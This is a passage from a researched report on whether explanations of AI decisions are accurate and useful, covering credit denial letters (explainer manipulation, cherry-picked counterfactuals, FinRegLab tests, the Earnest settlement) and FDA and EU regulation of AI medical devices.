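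These experiments show what a determined company could do, not how often companies do it. Companies are probably more often tempted to give explanations that are true but selective, which takes no technical skill. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical lender who tells a rejected woman that she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. This is true, and she gets the loan when she reapplies two years later, but the lender did not tell her that she would also have got it the first time if she had been a man.

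Hinns and colleagues call a counterfactual cherry-picked if it is not the best available under the lender's own stated criterion, such as changing as few inputs as possible. But a lender can look at the candidates before choosing which criterion to state. In one of their examples, the counterfactual that changes the fewest inputs changes the applicant's sex. If the lender instead states that it prefers the smallest overall distance, which is also a standard criterion, the best counterfactual is one that leaves her sex unchanged, with a distance of 1.025 against 1.044 for the first. Even auditors with full access to the procedure would often be unable to tell a cherry-picked explanation from an ordinary one, because the quality of honest explanations varies so much.

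### Defences against a biased explainer

A regulator can take some of these choices away from the lender by prescribing the method, its settings and the reference group before anyone sees the results. Hinns and colleagues recommend this kind of standardisation, along with records that let others reproduce each explanation, over trying to catch cherry-picking afterwards. Standardisation prevents the lender from choosing the most convenient explanation, but the lender can still build a model to suit the prescribed method. The deception that Slack and colleagues demonstrated works even when the regulator runs LIME or SHAP itself.

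Access to the model is a stronger defence. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner who can run the model should ignore the lender's explanations and test the model's decisions. A model that refuses people by race must do so with real applicants, even if its decisions on artificial ones look fair, so comparing its decisions on real records would expose it. An examiner who can also read the code may find a mechanism that treats artificial inputs differently. AXE, which also relies on real cases, offers a further check. Rawal and colleagues report that it detected this type of manipulation every time in their experiments, though a company that knew about the test might try to evade it.

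When an explanation is a simple model that imitates the black box, Aïvodji and colleagues suggest measuring how much fairness varies among all the imitations that match the black box about equally well. If some look fair and others very unfair, the regulator knows that the lender could choose among them and should not take the lender's choice at face value.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that explanations become redundant once an examiner can query the model. This is persuasive for detecting discrimination, which is easier to see across thousands of decisions than in one letter. It is less persuasive for an applicant with a mistake in her file, who still needs to know which facts to check. They also say that there is no single true reason for a complicated model's decision. That may be so, but many statements about the model are still true or false, such as the statement that it would have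 approved her with seven credit lines. A lender with a stake in the outcome can choose which true statements to make, and a rule has to limit that choice.

### What a rule would have to specify

A requirement that explanations be "faithful" leaves nearly all of these choices to the lender. To make the requirement checkable, a regulator would first have to turn it into a claim that can be tested against the model. A rule for refusal letters might be built as follows.

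| What the rule fixes | Possible wording for a lender | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | Changing a stated reason to a value typical of approved applicants lowers the estimated risk by a set amount | The lender defends an attribution that predicts nothing about changes |
| The model | The exact version, data processing and cut-off behind the decision | The lender tests a newer or simpler model |
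| The method | Named software and settings, one reference group, and fixed groups of related inputs | The lender picks the combination that gives the most convenient reasons |
| Replacement values | Values from real applicants who are otherwise similar | The test scores people who could not exist |
| The cases | A random sample of refusals that the examiner draws | The lender submits its best letters |
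| The pass mark | A minimum share of letters, well above what randomly chosen reasons would achieve | Any result counts as good enough |

The rule would also have to specify whether the examiner changes the stated reasons one at a time or together. In the model where either warning sign is enough to raise the risk, changing only one has no effect, so a letter that correctly named both would fail a one-at-a-time test. Changing both together would lower the risk to 0.1. But if the examiner only ever changes all the reasons together, a lender could add a false reason to three real ones without the test detecting it. The examiner would need to change the reasons one at a time, all together, and in smaller combinations.

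A letter could pass all of this and still leave out the most important reason, so the examiner would also have to change inputs missing from the letter and see whether any mattered more. The regulator could require the lender to state in advance how it chooses among counterfactuals, and to report separately whether changing a protected characteristic alone would have reversed the decision.

Passing a check is stronger evidence when the sample is larger. If an examiner checks 300 random letters and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A lender that refuses a million people a year could then be sending out about 10,000 wrong letters annually.

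If a model had to be explainable before use, the examiner would run these tests on past applications, and again whenever the lender refitted the model. If the lender instead had to explain decisions afterwards, the examiner could test the letters that people received, but only if the lender had kept the model version, the applicant's data and the settings behind each letter.

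## Are the reasons given for credit denials accurate and useful?

Some US car lenders had not checked the accuracy of the methods they used to choose the reasons in their denial letters, according to the CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025). The lenders scored applicants with machine-learning models, some of which used more than a thousand variables. Examiners ordered them to test and validate how they chose the principal reasons. By January 2025, when the CFPB published the findings, the lenders had revised their policies and submitted reports on their validation work, which examiners were still reviewing.

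The examiners found that the car lenders had not done the checks needed to know whether their denial letters were right. The letters may still have been mostly right. The CFPB gave no error rate and named no lender. To keep lenders anonymous, it writes about them in the plural even if a finding concerns only one, so the problem could be widespread or confined to a single company. At credit card lenders, examiners built alternative models to see whether racial disparities could be smaller, but the CFPB describes no similar test of the car lenders' letters.

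### How well explanation tools pick reasons

FinRegLab, a non-profit research centre, ran the most detailed public test of these methods with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess, two of the three economists who wrote *Unpacking the Black Box*. The test, reported in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), used credit-bureau records on a sample of just over 600,000 people who applied for a credit card in 2011 and 2012. The records provided 652 features, such as balances, late payments and recent credit checks.

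Four models were trained to predict serious default within two years. A logistic regression and a small neural network used 44 of the 652 features, while a boosted-tree model and a larger neural network used all of them. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who did not, the boosted-tree model ranked the defaulter as riskier 87% of the time, and the logistic regression did so 82% of the time.

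The researchers then sampled 3,000 applicants whose risk the boosted trees estimated at above 10%, and treated them as refused. Each explanation tool had to name four features that drove each refusal. Seven companies that sell such tools took part in the project, and five of them did this task. The researchers added four open-source versions. Of the nine tools, six were based on SHAP and three on LIME.

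Nobody knew the true reasons for the refusals, so the researchers compared the tools with features picked at random. In a matching test, they looked for another applicant who closely resembled the refused one on the four named features. If those features explained the refusal, the model should have refused the match too. In a change test, they changed the four features in the applicant's favour and reran the model to see whether it would approve the applicant.

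| How the four features were chosen | Matches approved, complex models | Approved after changes, complex models | Matches approved, logistic regression | Approved after changes, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest increases in risk | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| At random | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

The four SHAP tools that picked the features that had raised the applicant's risk the most did far better than chance on the complex models. The other two SHAP tools ranked features by the size of their effect in either direction, so they could list something that had helped the applicant as a reason for the denial. With the worse of these two, the complex models approved 24% of the matches. LIME was little better than chance on the complex models. On the logistic regression, it did better than the four SHAP tools in the change test but worse in the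 matching test. The commercial tools were no better overall than the free ones.

A feature can pass the matching test because it is correlated with the real cause. To check for this, Blattner and colleagues replaced each named feature with its closest correlate and repeated the change test. On the complex models, changing the features named by the four best tools always lowered predicted risk more than changing their correlates did. For LIME, this was true only 56% of the time.

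Even the best tools often named different reasons for the same refusal. On the complex models, any two of them shared an average of 1.8 features out of four. Lenders usually turn features into broader phrases before writing to applicants, so the researchers also compared the tools after grouping similar features. With 14 groups, such as "loan balance" and "severe delinquency", the overlap rose to about 2.3 out of four. It reached 3.1 when they grouped features only by type of loan, but an applicant would learn very little from a letter that gave "credit card" as a reason. About four-fifths of the disagreement remained with the 14 groups, although Blattner and colleagues write that much of it disappears with grouping.

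The study could not test how lenders turn features into the reasons stated in a denial letter, because the credit bureau required the researchers to hide the names of some features. The researchers' models were also less refined than those that lenders use. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (December 2023) concluded that some tools gave reliable information about a model, but that lenders, regulators and advocates still disagreed about whether that information was sufficient.

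### Whether acting on the reasons leads to approval

With the best tools, the complex models would still have refused about 87% of applicants after they improved all four features. Many applicants were far above the 10% limit, and in a model with 652 features, four rarely affect the result much. The test also changed each feature without adjusting related ones. A real applicant who pays down a card improves several at once, including her balance, her total debt and the share of her credit limit in use, so her chances may be better than the test suggests.

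The researchers also asked companies for a realistic route to approval within a year, ideally with no more than four changes. They told the companies which features a person could change in that time and how much people's records usually changed.

| Model | Features used | Average changes proposed | Applicants approved after the changes | Changes outside the range seen in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
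| Logistic regression | 44 | 8 | 80% | 27% |
| Small neural network | 44 | 7 | 66% | 32% |
| Boosted trees | 652 | 62 | 36% | 25% |
| Large neural network | 652 | 137 | 27% | 43% |

One tool found ways for 98% of applicants to be approved by a boosted-tree model, but it proposed an average of 235 changes for each. Another found ways for every applicant to be approved by a logistic regression model with four changes, but about half of those changes were more extreme than any the researchers had seen in a year of real data. Applicants got more usable advice when the model was simpler, though the advice was not always realistic.

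The reasons for a refusal also differed from the steps that would reverse it. For roughly a third of applicants, the changes a company suggested for getting approved involved none of the four features it had named as reasons. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) calls the problem "reasons without recourse," meaning that no change the applicant can make to the features the lender names would get her approved.

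A method for choosing the reasons for a denial can leave out the factor that would help an applicant most. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examined a procedure that a US bank had proposed for choosing reasons with a variant of SHAP. In their example, a short credit history and high card use together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit checks add 2.5. The procedure assigns 2 each to credit history and card use, so a letter with room for two reasons would list delinquency and credit checks. It would omit card use, even though lowering it would take the full 4 off the score.

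Yet lowering her card use would cut her score by 4, more than addressing either reason in the letter. If the credit bureau had misreported her card balance, she would have no reason to check it. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that ranking factors by what each would achieve alone would miss two problems that each trigger the same penalty.

### Letters written by language models

Researchers have proposed having a language model write the denial letter from a credit model's feature attributions. There is little public evidence on how many lenders do this. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) tested whether language models could preserve a ranking of reasons they were given, and whether they could work out the ranking themselves. It recommends using them to put auditable rankings into words, and advises against using them to replace the explanation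 method. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) warns that a fluent reason with no basis in the credit model may persuade an applicant more than the correct one.

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) includes a sample letter about an applicant in a German loan dataset, written by Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.6. The letter gives the 48-month term as the strongest reason for the refusal, compares it with an average of about 18 months among approved applicants, and recommends asking for a shorter loan. This is far more helpful than giving only "length of loan" as the reason. But the credit model put her risk at 70% against a limit of 25%, and a SHAP value cannot show how much a shorter term would lower it. The advice was a guess unless the lender reran the credit model with an 18-month loan.

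Advice on how to reverse a refusal can fail even when the rules are simple and the stated reason is true. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, had 20 language models explain refusals under seven sets of rules, including those for US food assistance, public housing and student aid. In one case, a family applying for public housing had too much in assets and also owned a suitable home, either of which disqualified it. The explanation mentioned only the assets. If the family had acted on it, they would have been refused again because of the home.

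In Arunkumar's study of refusals with several reasons, 37% of the AI models' explanations that fully stated at least one true reason named nothing the applicant could change to get a different answer. Checking whether the stated reasons were true identified these explanations no better than chance. The strongest models named enough to reverse the refusal in 92% to 99% of such cases, and asking for every applicable rule helped the weaker ones. These rates may not carry over to credit letters, because Arunkumar gave the models the full rules and asked for a short note for an audit log. A lender with a black-box model has no such list of rules to provide.

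### The Earnest settlement

In July 2025, the student loan company Earnest Operations agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle several allegations, including that it sent inaccurate denial notices. Most of the allegations were about discrimination, according to the Attorney General's press release, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). Earnest denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them.

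The *Assurance of Discontinuance*, Earnest's settlement with the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, describes how the notices allegedly went wrong. Staff who refused an application chose up to three reasons from a drop-down menu. At various times, the menu left out factors that Earnest's models used, such as an applicant's type of degree, the rank of her school and the default rate of its former students. If the real reason was missing, staff picked another. Earnest also used a model to generate reasons automatically. When it failed to produce a specific reason, an employee had to work out why the scoring model had rejected the applicant, without any insight into how it had produced that result.

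Model complexity was only part of the problem. Earnest's model for refinancing student loans began as a scorecard, with variables and weights that people had chosen. Staff could in principle have traced every point, but the denial letter could still have been false if the list of reasons to choose from left out the true one. FinRegLab could not test the step of choosing reasons from a list, and requiring interpretable models would not fix an incomplete list.

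For Earnest, the settlement turned a duty to explain denials afterwards into something close to a requirement that its models be explainable before use. Earnest must have methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models for credit decisions, and it must be able to validate every reason on every notice. It must also keep records of its algorithmic decisions for four years and report to the state on its compliance. The settlement does not define "interpretable" or specifically require Earnest to send corrected letters to past applicants. It came two months after the CFPB withdrew its circulars, and the state relied on the federal notice rules through its own consumer protection law.

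Staff can also hide the real reason on purpose. *Accuracy of Adverse Action Notices* (2023), a blog post by the compliance firm Asurity, reports a November 2023 CFPB order against a major bank, Citibank, over inaccurate reasons, among other allegations. The CFPB said that employees had singled out credit card applicants with Armenian-sounding surnames and given them false reasons for refusals. Even a perfect explanation of a scoring model would not have revealed this, because the discrimination came from employees.

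### What applicants understand and do

Supporters of the 1970s legislation expected denial notices to have a "pervasive and valuable educational benefit" (quoted in Collazo, 2021, *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*). There is still very little evidence on whether they do. In a survey of 200 lenders by VantageScore, a credit-scoring company, more than 75% worried that consumers did not understand the notices, and only 10% thought their customers understood the reason codes well (CNNMoney, 2014). The survey recorded lenders' opinions and did not test customers' understanding.

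PYMNTS's *63% of Cardholders Don't Understand Credit Limit Decisions* takes its title from the main result of a survey of 2,199 cardholders. Many of these decisions were automatic increases, which require no denial notice, so the 63% figure does not measure how well people understand the reasons for a refusal.

There appears to be no good public data on how many people dispute an error after reading a denial notice, get the denial reversed, or win approval later by acting on the stated reasons. Lenders could supply much of this data, since they know whom they denied, what reasons they gave and who applied again. A lender could also randomly assign denied applicants different versions of an accurate notice and compare how many found errors or later qualified.

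Credit reports contain errors worth finding. In a 2012 study, the Federal Trade Commission helped about 1,000 consumers check theirs. One in five had an error that a credit bureau corrected, and about one in 20 moved into a better risk category because the correction raised their score. But these people had expert help and were not responding to a refusal. An applicant refused over her credit report has 60 days to get the details, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*. She usually has to look for any errors alone.

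### What the duty has achieved

The clearest effects of the notice rule are on lenders. Blattner and colleagues report that many lenders avoided machine learning, or used only limited forms of it, because they were unsure whether they could understand the models well enough to trust them and comply with the law. Some developers design the model around the explanations they will have to give. The rule therefore influences models before anyone uses them, even though no regulator has to approve the explanations. It also gave CFPB examiners and Massachusetts a legal basis for demanding that lenders check the reasons they give.

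Applicants cannot easily check whether the reason they were given is the real one. A false reason often describes the applicant accurately, even though it did not cause the denial. If a lender cites high card balances and the applicant does have them, the letter will look correct to her. She cannot see other applicants' letters, and she may never think of the reason the lender left out.

An applicant who follows the advice in a denial letter learns little about whether the reasons it gave were accurate. Suppose one letter in ten names four features at random and the rest come from one of the best tools in the FinRegLab study. On the complex models, 98% of applicants given random reasons would still be refused after improving those features, as would 87% of those given the best available reasons. A second refusal would therefore raise the probability that an applicant's reasons were chosen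 at random from 10% to only about 11%. A lender could learn more by running the same test on 3,000 refusals, because it could expect about 390 approvals if its tool was as good as the best ones and about 60 if the tool chose reasons at random.

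## Does medical device approval depend on explanation?

A US company can sell an AI medical device that nobody can explain, provided it satisfies the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the device is safe and effective for its intended use. Explanation changes a product's legal status only for some software that advises clinicians, which is exempt from device regulation if the clinicians can review the basis for its advice.

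The FDA authorised LumineticsCore, first sold as IDx-DR, in April 2018, although the device does not explain its results. It checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes in clinics with no eye specialist, and the result is an instruction either to refer the patient or to screen again in 12 months. Authorisation followed a trial at 10 primary care sites, in which 198 of the 819 patients with usable results had more than mild disease. The device caught 173 of them and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621 patients. The FDA's conditions for this type of device include clinical performance data, staff training and tests with users, but not an explanation of why it flagged or cleared a particular patient. In ordinary use, patients like the 25 it missed would be sent home until their next screening, and their doctors would have no explanation to check.

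### Three routes to market

The FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries after its 4 September 2026 update, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) breaks the total down by route to market.

| Route | Type of device | What the company must show | AI devices |
|---|---|---|---|
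| 510(k) clearance | Similar to one already on the market | Substantial equivalence to the earlier device | 1,553 |
| De Novo classification | New, with low or moderate risk | That safeguards set by the FDA give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | 40 |
| Premarket approval | High risk | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, usually from clinical trials | 21 |

About 96% of the devices went through 510(k), the least demanding route. The company picks an earlier device, called a predicate, with the same intended use. If the technology differs, the company must show that the difference raises no new kind of safety question and that its device is as safe and effective as the predicate. A maker of software that finds lung nodules could do this by running the software on stored scans and comparing its accuracy with the predicate's, without following any patients. The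 new device can be a neural network that nobody can interpret if the predicate was one too.

A De Novo decision creates a new category of device, and the FDA sets special controls that later devices in the category must meet. Once authorised, a De Novo device can serve as a predicate, so LumineticsCore's competitors could use 510(k). If the FDA wanted to require explanations for a type of device, it could make them a special control. Premarket approval gives the FDA more freedom to set conditions, but only 21 AI devices have gone through it.

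All three routes require an outside body to authorise a device before it is used. The FDA's reviewers may ask how a model works, and a poor answer could make them doubt the test results. They can still authorise the device if they find that it performs well enough.

### Transparency and planned changes

In January 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance recommending that labelling for AI devices describe the model's inputs, the meaning of its output, its general design, the data behind it, its accuracy in different groups of patients and its known limitations. If a device adds a visualisation to its output, the label should explain that too. These recommendations do not require a device to give reasons for individual outputs.

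The draft treats a model that users cannot understand as a risk for the company to manage. A doctor who does not understand an output may misuse it or fail to notice that the device is malfunctioning. The company can respond with clearer labelling, a better screen design or usability tests, without replacing the model. FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, a set of principles written with the Canadian and British regulators, similarly recommends giving users the logic behind an output when that information is "available and easily understood".

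The draft has been out for almost two years. In October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA had made finishing it a priority for fiscal year 2027, along with drafting guidance on generative AI.

The FDA issued its final guidance on planned model changes on 4 December 2024, according to *FDA Issues Draft Lifecycle Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. A company can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device, describing the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission. For example, it might retrain a model on images from a new scanner and release the update if accuracy stays above an agreed level. The plans keep a changing model under control, as the French rule for public agencies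 does, but they do not require anyone to explain the model.

Mesko found no device on the September list that used generative AI. But some devices that use it are reaching patients through a pilot called TEMPO, and the FDA (2026) announced the pilot's first manufacturer in July. 康 (2026) reports that the pilot lets companies put some devices on the market before authorisation, and names products from Cadence and Limbic. The article, *美國FDA推試點計畫 加速生成式AI醫療設備上市*, is a Taiwanese news report based on coverage by the health news site STAT.

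In August, the FDA (2026) also asked for comments on how to regulate generative AI devices. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes the proposed risk grading, which combines how independently a device acts with how much harm a wrong output could do. Neither measure depends on whether anyone can explain the output.

### Software that avoids review by explaining itself

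The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded clinical decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria. The FDA interprets these criteria in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The current version, dated 29 January, makes a minor correction to the one issued on 6 January.

To qualify, software must work with medical information, such as diagnoses, test results and published studies, and must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must support a health professional's decision without directing it. Its maker must also intend it to let the professional "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that she does not rely mainly on the software.

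Two of the FDA's examples are nearly identical programs, one for chemotherapy and one for depression. Each uses a patient's diagnosis and demographic details to search a database of clinical studies, then gives the doctor a ranked list of treatments. The FDA treats the chemotherapy program as exempt but the depression program as a regulated device.

| | Chemotherapy program | Depression program |
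|---|---|---|
| Tells the doctor which patient data it used | Yes | Yes |
| Gives her enough time to review the studies | Yes | Yes |
| Provides the full study reports | Yes | No |
| Identifies the studies that best match the patient | Yes | No |
| Shows warnings and contraindications | Yes | No |
| Legal status | Not a device | Device |

An oncologist using the first program can open the studies, see how many patients they had, check whether those patients resembled hers and disagree with the ranking. A psychiatrist using the depression program can see its inputs and outputs but cannot check how it got from one to the other. Its maker could probably take it out of device regulation by adding the material needed for that check, without changing its recommendations.

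The depression program can still go on sale without the exemption if it meets the ordinary device rules, so the exemption does not make explanation a condition of sale. Its maker can either show clinicians the basis for the advice or show the FDA evidence that the product works. Accepting the first in place of the second makes sense if clinicians check the basis. But a busy doctor may accept the first drug on the list without opening a study, and then nobody has tested the advice. The legal criterion depends on what the maker intends the software to let doctors do. The FDA says only that "in some cases" developers may need to test whether users can review the basis in practice. No official has to confirm that a product is exempt before its maker sells it, though the FDA can object later.

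A third example, closer to a true black box, is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using the patient's records and the radiologist's written report. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. The FDA treats it as a device because the maker does not adequately disclose the inputs, gives too little detail about the training and testing data, and does not tell the doctor which variables most influenced the recommendation. A company could try to identify those variables with a feature attribution method such as SHAP. But the guidance sets no test of whether the attribution is faithful, so the company could claim the exemption with a list that misdescribed its model.

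The exemption also excludes most medical AI. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of the 1,614 authorised devices, and software that analyses scans cannot qualify, however clear its explanations are. Software for patients cannot qualify either. The FDA excludes urgent uses such as sepsis alarms partly because clinicians would not have time to review the reasoning, and people under time pressure are more likely to accept a computer's suggestion.

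Lawyers disagree about how much the January revision changed. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, think the FDA now reads the exemption more broadly and expects less disclosure, so companies can describe their methods in more general terms. They welcome the relief for makers of complex or proprietary algorithms but ask whether the FDA has put innovation ahead of patient safety. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says the revision is not a fundamental deregulatory shift, since many old policies remain.

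The most practical change is that the FDA will not enforce the device rules for software that gives one answer instead of a list, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The FDA still says that such software fails the criterion on supporting a decision. The policy can now cover a program that predicts future heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but not one that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours. The duty to show the basis for its predictions matters more than before for the first program, because no reviewer will have looked at its accuracy.

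### Device rules in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent exemption. In a 2017 case brought by the French industry body Snitem (C-329/16), the Court of Justice held, under the earlier rules, that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions and excessive doses. The FDA, by contrast, lists drug-interaction alerts among the functions that can be exempt.

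Under the current regulation, most software that informs diagnosis or treatment falls into class IIa or higher, and a private assessor called a notified body must certify it. The company has to provide a clinical evaluation and show that the software performs reliably. As in the United States, the software can be certified without explaining individual outputs.

From August 2028, Article 13 of the AI Act is due to add a duty to let users interpret an AI device's output. The Act's right to an explanation will cover the triage of emergency patients but not medical devices in general, so a patient would usually have no such right if an AI device misread their scan.

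### What the public can learn about an authorised device

The FDA publishes a summary of most authorised devices. Hospitals, researchers and patients rely on these summaries because they cannot see the full application. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored the summaries of 1,012 devices on a 17-point scale covering the model, its data and its performance. The average score was 3.3. Scores rose by only 0.88 points after the FDA and its foreign partners published principles of good practice in 2021. More than half of the summaries reported no measure of performance.

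Reporting for newer devices is not much better. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined 168 devices from 2024 and found that fewer than a fifth of their summaries gave complete figures for sensitivity (the share of sick patients a device detects) and specificity (the share of healthy ones it clears). Patients' race or ethnicity appeared in 15.5% of the summaries, and a plan for future changes to the device in 16.7%.

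A company may submit much more evidence to the FDA than a thin public summary shows. But when summaries are thin, a hospital choosing between two devices often cannot tell which would work better on its patients. Lui and Wang (2026) hypothesize in *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries* that even a detailed summary may give outsiders few ways to assess a device, but they have not yet tested this.

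The available evidence is mostly about accuracy on past cases. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* covered 903 devices and found clinical performance studies for 56% of them. Another 24% had summaries stating that the company had done none. Only 12 of the studies were randomised. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) looked for evidence that devices improved patients' health, such as by reducing deaths or readmissions. Only 34 devices had links to registered prospective trials, and three had been evaluated on such outcomes. Lunde found the trials through links on the FDA's pages and searched for publications automatically, so the true numbers are probably higher, though they would have to be many times higher for such testing to be common.

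Reports made after authorisation reveal some failures. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 reported adverse events among 691 devices: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee and colleagues (2025) found 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 devices, often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and devices with no reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled.

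These figures almost certainly miss many wrong outputs, which are harder for staff to notice than crashes. If the software and the radiologist both overlook a small tumour, the cancer may be found two years later at another hospital, where nobody thinks to report the software. An explanation might help an investigator trace such a mistake if someone suspected the device and the hospital had kept the scan and the model version.

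### Whether evidence can stand in for understanding

Doctors have often used treatments that nobody could explain. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, the philosopher Alex John London (2019) points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and have long used lithium for bipolar disorder without being sure why it helps. They had good reason to use both because patients got better. London argues that it would be a mistake to hold AI to a stricter standard and give up accuracy to get an explanation.

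A convincing explanation can also be dangerous. After a heart attack, patients with extra heartbeats are more likely to die, so in the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs that suppress those beats. In a large randomised trial, 7.7% of patients taking either of two such drugs died within about ten months, compared with 3.0% on placebo. The drugs did suppress the extra beats, but doctors had wrongly concluded that this would help patients survive.

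Two papers from 2021 apply this reasoning to post hoc explanations. In *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues argue that a second algorithm's approximation of a black box gives doctors a false sense of understanding, and that regulators should focus on how a device performs when its intended users operate it. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam make a related case in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. Their example is the heatmap, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced a model. It may show that one area of a lung influenced the model, but not whether the model responded to signs of pneumonia there or to something irrelevant in the same place. The doctor has to guess, and will tend to assume that the model responded to what she would have looked for. Ghassemi and her colleagues recommend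 thorough testing in varied groups of patients, and see explanations as more useful to developers looking for faults than to doctors treating individuals.

The MASAI trial in Sweden shows that good evidence of this kind is possible. It randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening in which AI helped decide how many should read it. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, with a similar rate of false alarms and 44% less reading work. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the trial did not test AI without any explanation, but it did measure the effect on cancer detection without anyone having to work out how the network recognised a tumour.

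The comparison with drugs is limited because an aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital, while a model's accuracy can depend on the scanner, the local patients and how staff record information. Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained a network on X-rays from two hospital systems. Given one patient with pneumonia and one without, it ranked them correctly 93% of the time on new images from those systems but only 82% of the time at a third. Pneumonia was present in 34% of the images from one of the original systems and about 1% of those from the other. Networks could tell almost perfectly which system an X-ray came from, and could use that to improve their scores.

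The FDA's draft guidance warns about the same problem. If every melanoma image in a dataset includes a ruler, a model may learn to detect rulers. Testing will not expose the fault if the test images have rulers too, so the draft recommends test data from sites that played no part in the model's development. Zech's result suggests that this works, because testing at a third hospital system revealed the problem without any explanation of individual outputs.

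Even a model that behaves identically everywhere can mislead when the patients change. In the LumineticsCore trial, 24% of patients had the disease, and 73% of those the device flagged really had it. In a clinic where 5% have the disease, the same sensitivity and specificity would give

(0.05 × 0.874) / (0.05 × 0.874 + 0.95 × 0.105) ≈ 0.30

so about 70% of its referrals would be false alarms. A heatmap of one patient's retina would not tell the doctor this. She needs the device's accuracy figures and the rate of disease in her own clinic.

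Some faults are very hard to find by testing accuracy. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes models that researchers built in the 1990s to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could send low-risk patients home. One model, made of readable rules, had learned that asthma lowered the risk of death. Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often in the data, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care and the extra treatment saved many of them. A more accurate neural network trained on the same data had presumably learned the same pattern, so the researchers decided not to use it on patients.

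Testing that network at another hospital would probably have made it look even safer, because doctors there would also have treated asthma patients aggressively. The prediction would have failed only once doctors acted on it and sent those patients home. A trial could have found the fault, but some patients would have died in the process, whereas a doctor reading the rules could find it in a minute. This is the best medical argument for requiring someone to understand a model before it is used, and it applies whenever past treatment has affected the outcomes in the data.

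It is a better argument for interpretable models than for post hoc explanations. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) used heatmaps, among other methods, to show that networks for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays relied partly on text markers at the edges of the images. But Adebayo and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, found that common methods often failed to reveal a shortcut to people who did not already know what to look for, especially when the shortcut was diffuse, such as blur.

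London, Babic and Ghassemi's arguments all depend on the device having been tested properly. Most authorised AI devices have reached the market through comparison with an earlier product, and very few have trials of the kind that justified aspirin or lithium. These arguments support approving the software in the MASAI trial, but they give much less support to approving a device with no prospective study, because doctors would be using it without an explanation or good evidence.

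### Whether explanations help clinicians catch errors

Doctors are supposed to catch a medical device's errors, and explanations are supposed to help them. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations do help in a randomised study in *JAMA*, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. Some of the AI predictions came from a reasonable model and others from deliberately biased ones, such as one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps meant to explain the predictions.

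| What the clinician saw | Diagnostic accuracy compared with no AI (73.0%) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | 2.9 points higher |
| Standard model with heatmap | 4.4 points higher |
| Biased model | 11.3 points lower |
| Biased model with heatmap | 9.1 points lower |

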